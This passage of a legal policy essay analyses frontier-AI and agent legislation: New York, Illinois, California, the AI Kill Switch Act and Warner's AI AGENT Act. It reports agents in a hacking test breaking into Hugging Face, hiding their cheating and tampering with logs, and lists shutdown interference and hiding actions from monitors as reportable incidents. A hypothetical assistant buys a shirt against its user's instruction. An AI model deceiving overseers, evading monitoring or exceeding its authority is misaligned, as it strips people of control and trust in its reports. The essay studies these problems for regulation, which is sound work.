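New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The original act covered only models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final version uses California's definition. From 1 January 2027, developers must report incidents within 72 hours.

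New York also comes closer to requiring a licence. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (Public.Law), a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The developer must renew the statement at least every two years and pay a share of the cost of oversight.

Illinois's SB 315 became law on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same thresholds and a 72-hour reporting rule. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers have until January 2028 to publish their plans and start hiring an independent auditor every year. The auditor may see unredacted documents, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The audit covers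 the developer's internal controls and compliance with the law, but it need not establish whether the model is safe.

### Dangerous capability: what the developers must assess

California and Illinois define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things:

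- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight and either carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

The last item resembles the UK's "traffic infraction" because both put an imaginary person in the software's place. The UK's Act specifies that nothing can be proved about that person's state of mind, while the American definitions don't specify what an imaginary person committing theft intended.

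Both legislatures left it to large developers to decide how capable a model must be before it counts as dangerous. Each developer must set its own thresholds and describe how it tests for them. This lets companies improve their tests without waiting for an amendment. It also gives them a reason to promise less in their plans, since California can penalise a developer for breaking its own plan.

The break-in at Hugging Face is hard to fit into California's definition of a critical safety incident. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The best remaining argument for including the break-in is that the agents deceived their developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, since Painter testified that they tried to hide their cheating and interfere with logs. The statute excludes deception that a test was designed to elicit, but OpenAI was testing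 for hacking, not deception. The state would still have to show that the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", which OpenAI could dispute.

The state laws address unreleased models more clearly than the EU AI Act, which is product legislation and may not cover models still in testing. They require large developers to assess the risks from using their models internally and to send the state a summary, normally every three months.

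Some federal bills would rely less on developers' own judgment. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed a Secure AI Development Act that would make government testing mandatory for the most advanced models, according to *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (Curi, 2026). A bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require developers of those models to report dangerous capabilities and incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026). A developer would then have to report that its model could break into other companies' systems even if the model had not yet done so. Hawley and Murphy's bill also applies to models that can hack, but it imposes liability.

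None of the three state laws helps much with smaller accidents. The harm in the cases of the poisoned tenant and the copied customer list falls far below the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, however powerful the model behind the agent.

### Autonomy: rules written for agents

Moran and Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. They present the bill as a response to agents, but it does not define "agent". It would apply to companies that operate an AI system developed with more than $100 million of computing power, offer that system to others, and earn at least $500 million a year from it.

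Autonomy matters at the next stage, when something goes wrong. The company would have to report any of four kinds of incident within 15 days:

- The system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut down.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
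- It enters a "loss-of-control scenario", which means that it pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

The company would also have to be able to cut off users and shut the system down. After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order it to do so, with a penalty of up to $20 million for each day it disobeyed. The company could ask for reconsideration but would have to comply in the meantime.

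ICLE warns of "targeting errors", rules that are too broad and too narrow at once, and the loss-of-control definition is an example. Its literal wording might cover an assistant that buys a $30 shirt after its user told it only to look, so a company with millions of users could have to report thousands of such purchases. The definition may also be too narrow, because it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the Hugging Face break-in began in a test. The bill does not define "other structured testing", so the exclusion might apply even if the government argued that the agents had left the "controlled environment" to which the bill limits red-teaming. Congress could resolve this by ending the exclusion as soon as a system reaches computers outside the test.

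The bill also depends on a company controlling the system. *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, quotes him conceding that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, which users download and run themselves. Where a switch exists, using it could stop a hospital's agents along with the landlord's, because many deployers rely on the same model. The bill therefore has the department consider milder measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability or moving essential services to a backup.

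Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced on 21 July, defines the agents it covers. The June discussion draft, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), calls them "custodial user agents", meaning software agents that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large online platform on her behalf, within limits. The user has the right to withdraw permission. A platform is large if it has more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States.

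Coverage therefore depends on authorisation rather than on how autonomous the agent is. An assistant that asks before every click would be covered, while a highly autonomous agent that never uses a large platform would not. Providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission. Their agents would have to follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations, avoid foreseeable harm to the user, keep records the user can see, and get the user's permission before passing their authority to another company's agent. No contract could waive these duties.

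In the shirt example, the purchase would breach the user's directions, and she would be entitled to a record of what the agent did. But the draft places the duties on the agent, which is software and cannot pay a fine. Its provider must take reasonable measures to ensure compliance, and the agent's violations count against the provider when they form a "pattern or practice", so one unwanted shirt may not be enough. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) adds that the introduced bill does not settle when an agent can bind its user to a contract, or who bears the loss when it exceeds its authority.

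Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, doubts that anyone can yet check whether an agent is loyal. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Goodman (2026) explains that a record of what an agent did does not reliably show why. An agent that wrongly guesses that its user prefers a certain brand may look the same as one that secretly favours that brand. She does not consider this problem fatal, because government can push companies to develop auditing methods. But the bill gives much of the work to the FTC, which she thinks has become less independent since the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss its commissioners.

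Singapore's government published its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, and to decide in advance which actions need a person's approval. The landlord needed this advice before he connected his agent to the alarms. He could have ignored it, though a court might treat such guidance as evidence of what reasonable care requires.

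China requires companies to register generative AI services they offer to the public. Nair (2026) reports in *The Federal Agent Regulation Gap* that China's approval process treats agents as another such service and does not separately consider the risks of software that acts over many steps.

| Rule | Trigger | Who is bound | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, with further duties above $500 million in revenue | Developers | In force |
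| New York's RAISE Act | The same definition of a frontier model | Developers | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The same thresholds as California | Developers | Takes effect in January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Computing cost and revenue, then signs of lost control | Companies that operate a large system and offer it to others | Bill |
| AI AGENT Act | A user's authorisation to act on a large platform | Agent providers and platforms | Bill |
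| Singapore's framework | Use of agents that plan and act over several steps | Nobody, since it is voluntary | Published |

The two federal bills will lapse if the current Congress doesn't pass them before it ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

### How well each trigger holds

From 2027, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider whether a developer can apply a definition before training starts, how simple it is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These criteria favour defining models by training compute rather than by direct tests of capability.

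The legislature knew that compute was only a proxy. It acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose a catastrophic risk, and that California may then need another law. Better training methods make this more likely, because they let developers reach the same capability with less computation. Cheaper chips, meanwhile, bring more models over the threshold, including some that are no longer unusually capable.

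By contrast, a threshold in dollars exempts larger training runs as computing gets cheaper. If 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million, a model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations would cost $150 million, and the Kill Switch Act could apply to it. If the price of computing then halved, an identical new model would cost $75 million and be exempt, although it would be just as dangerous.

Test scores are a more direct measure of what a model can do, but they can become useless within months. On ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test made up of visual puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 5 per cent in 2024, and the company's o3 scored 75.7 per cent that December. The test's organisers have since released harder versions, and frontier models scored under 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 when it launched in March 2026. If a law applied to models scoring above 50 per cent on one version, legislators might have to choose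 a new test or score each time ordinary models caught up.

A model's score also depends on how testers run it. The ARC Prize reported that o3's score on ARC-AGI-1 rose to 87.5 per cent when testers let it use far more computation. A statute based on scores would have to specify how much computation and which tools are allowed, and someone would have to keep that specification up to date. Developers would also have a reason to test a model under conditions that lower its score if a low score exempted it. These problems are smaller when a law uses tests to decide what precautions a developer must take, as the state laws do, because the developer is covered whatever the score.

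Autonomy is the trigger closest to what makes an agent different, but it can vary between deployments of the same product. The deployer decides which steps need approval, and the developer may not know what its customers will choose, so a duty that depends on autonomy suits deployers better. For example, a law could require a firm to keep linked records of instructions and payments whenever its software may spend money without approval. An inspector could check the agent's permissions without judging how intelligent it is. But a firm could avoid the duty by paying someone to click "approve", so the law would need a test of meaningful involvement like the one in data protection law.

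### Cost, evasion and obsolescence

ICLE objects that compliance has fixed costs, which small firms can least afford. If legal review and documentation cost $2 million a year, that is 0.4 per cent of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 20 per cent for one earning $10 million. The revenue thresholds answer this objection, but they also treat a well-funded start-up with little revenue leniently. Warner's draft is less careful, because it counts a person who runs an agent solely for herself as a provider. A hobbyist might therefore have to register with the FTC before her own software could use a platform's interface.

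ICLE also cites an estimate that differing state privacy laws could cost businesses more than $1 trillion over ten years. That estimate is a poor guide to the cost of frontier laws, which apply to far fewer companies and differ much less from state to state. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three states have created a de facto national standard. This weakens ICLE's complaint about a patchwork but supports its complaint that a few states end up governing the whole country. ICLE wants Congress to override state laws on how companies design and train models. California has partly prepared for that, since a developer can meet the state's incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent or stricter federal rule that the state has approved.

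SB 53 makes it harder for a company to avoid coverage by staying just under a threshold. It adds later training to the original total, so a developer cannot avoid the law by splitting the work into two stages, and it counts the revenue of affiliated companies. A firm that only modifies someone else's frontier model probably isn't covered, because it must itself have used enough computing power to cross the threshold. But the definition does not mention computation used to run a large model to produce training data for a smaller one. If that computation does not count, the smaller model could gain much of the larger one's ability and remain exempt.

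The laws and bills differ most in how they keep their definitions up to date. California's department can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. The Kill Switch Act would make the Department of Homeland Security update them by rule every year, after considering the systems' capabilities and the burden on small businesses. Updating by rule is faster, but Ohm's criticism of the wiretapping rules applies here too, because officials could extend the law to companies that Congress never discussed. Limiting the annual rule to the thresholds and fixing the duties in the statute would reduce that danger.

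ICLE recommends both sunset clauses and periodic review. SB 53 requires review but has no expiry date, which seems the better choice for a duty to report incidents. If that duty expired because the legislature couldn't agree on a renewal, the state would lose the information it needed to decide whether the law was still useful. A sunset makes more sense for the threshold alone, since legislators would have to set a new number while the rest of the law stayed in force.

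*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) proposes a less detailed approach for the UK, in which a flexible regulator would apply broad principles to the most advanced AI development. It could react to a dangerous model below any computing threshold, but developers would be less certain what it required.

### Identifying agents to websites

Some problems with agents need shared arrangements that existing law does not provide. For example, when a customer's agent visits a shop's website, the shop cannot easily tell it from a malicious bot, and the agent has no general right to enter. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) describes an arms race in which websites block automated visitors and developers disguise them as people.

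The law mostly gives websites ways to exclude software. They can ban agents in their terms of service or, as Amazon did with Perplexity, sue under the hacking statute. They may also be able to sue for trespass. In 2000 a court ordered a company to stop running a program on eBay that made up about 1.5 per cent of the site's daily traffic. Three years later, California's supreme court rejected Intel's claim against a man who had sent mass emails to its employees, because the emails had not damaged or impaired its computers. None of these laws requires an agent to identify itself, or a website to admit an agent that does so honestly.

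Pattison and colleagues propose three principles. First, people who may use a service should normally be able to use it through an authorised agent. Second, agents should identify themselves, and websites should disclose how they treat agents. Third, any restriction should address a concrete risk, such as fraud or overloaded servers, by the least restrictive means, so a shop could not exclude outside agents simply to protect its own shopping assistant.

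The agent would present a digital credential proving that a user had authorised it. Where people may browse anonymously, the agent could prove this without naming the user. Warner's draft would have the government's standards institute find or develop standards for credentials that limit what an agent may do. If the credential in the shirt example had allowed the agent to search but not buy, the retailer's system could have refused the order.

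Websites have reasonable objections to agent access. Some told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one question may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person. Warner's draft would let platforms charge a proportionate fee for heavy use. Lost advertising revenue is harder to resolve. Pattison and colleagues compare agents to ad-blocking software, which people may lawfully use. But websites are also generally free to turn away visitors who block ads. Pattison and colleagues also argue that an agent, unlike a friend who borrows a password, gains nothing for itself and is not a lost customer. That is true of the software, but the company that supplies the agent may earn a subscription fee from access that the website pays to provide.

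They doubt the FTC could create a general right of access under its present powers, because courts have recently struck down several of its major rules. The FTC might still treat secret blocking of agents as deceptive. A broader right would need legislation, and they think rules on identification and disclosure are the most likely to pass.

Identification will work best for providers that want their agents to be recognised. Warner's bill would give registered agents a separate way to access each large platform, but Davis Wright Tremaine points out that it does not address agents that control a user's own browser and appear to be the user. A provider that disliked the bill's duties could keep operating its agent through the user's browser, and the platform would still have to work out whether the visitor was a person.
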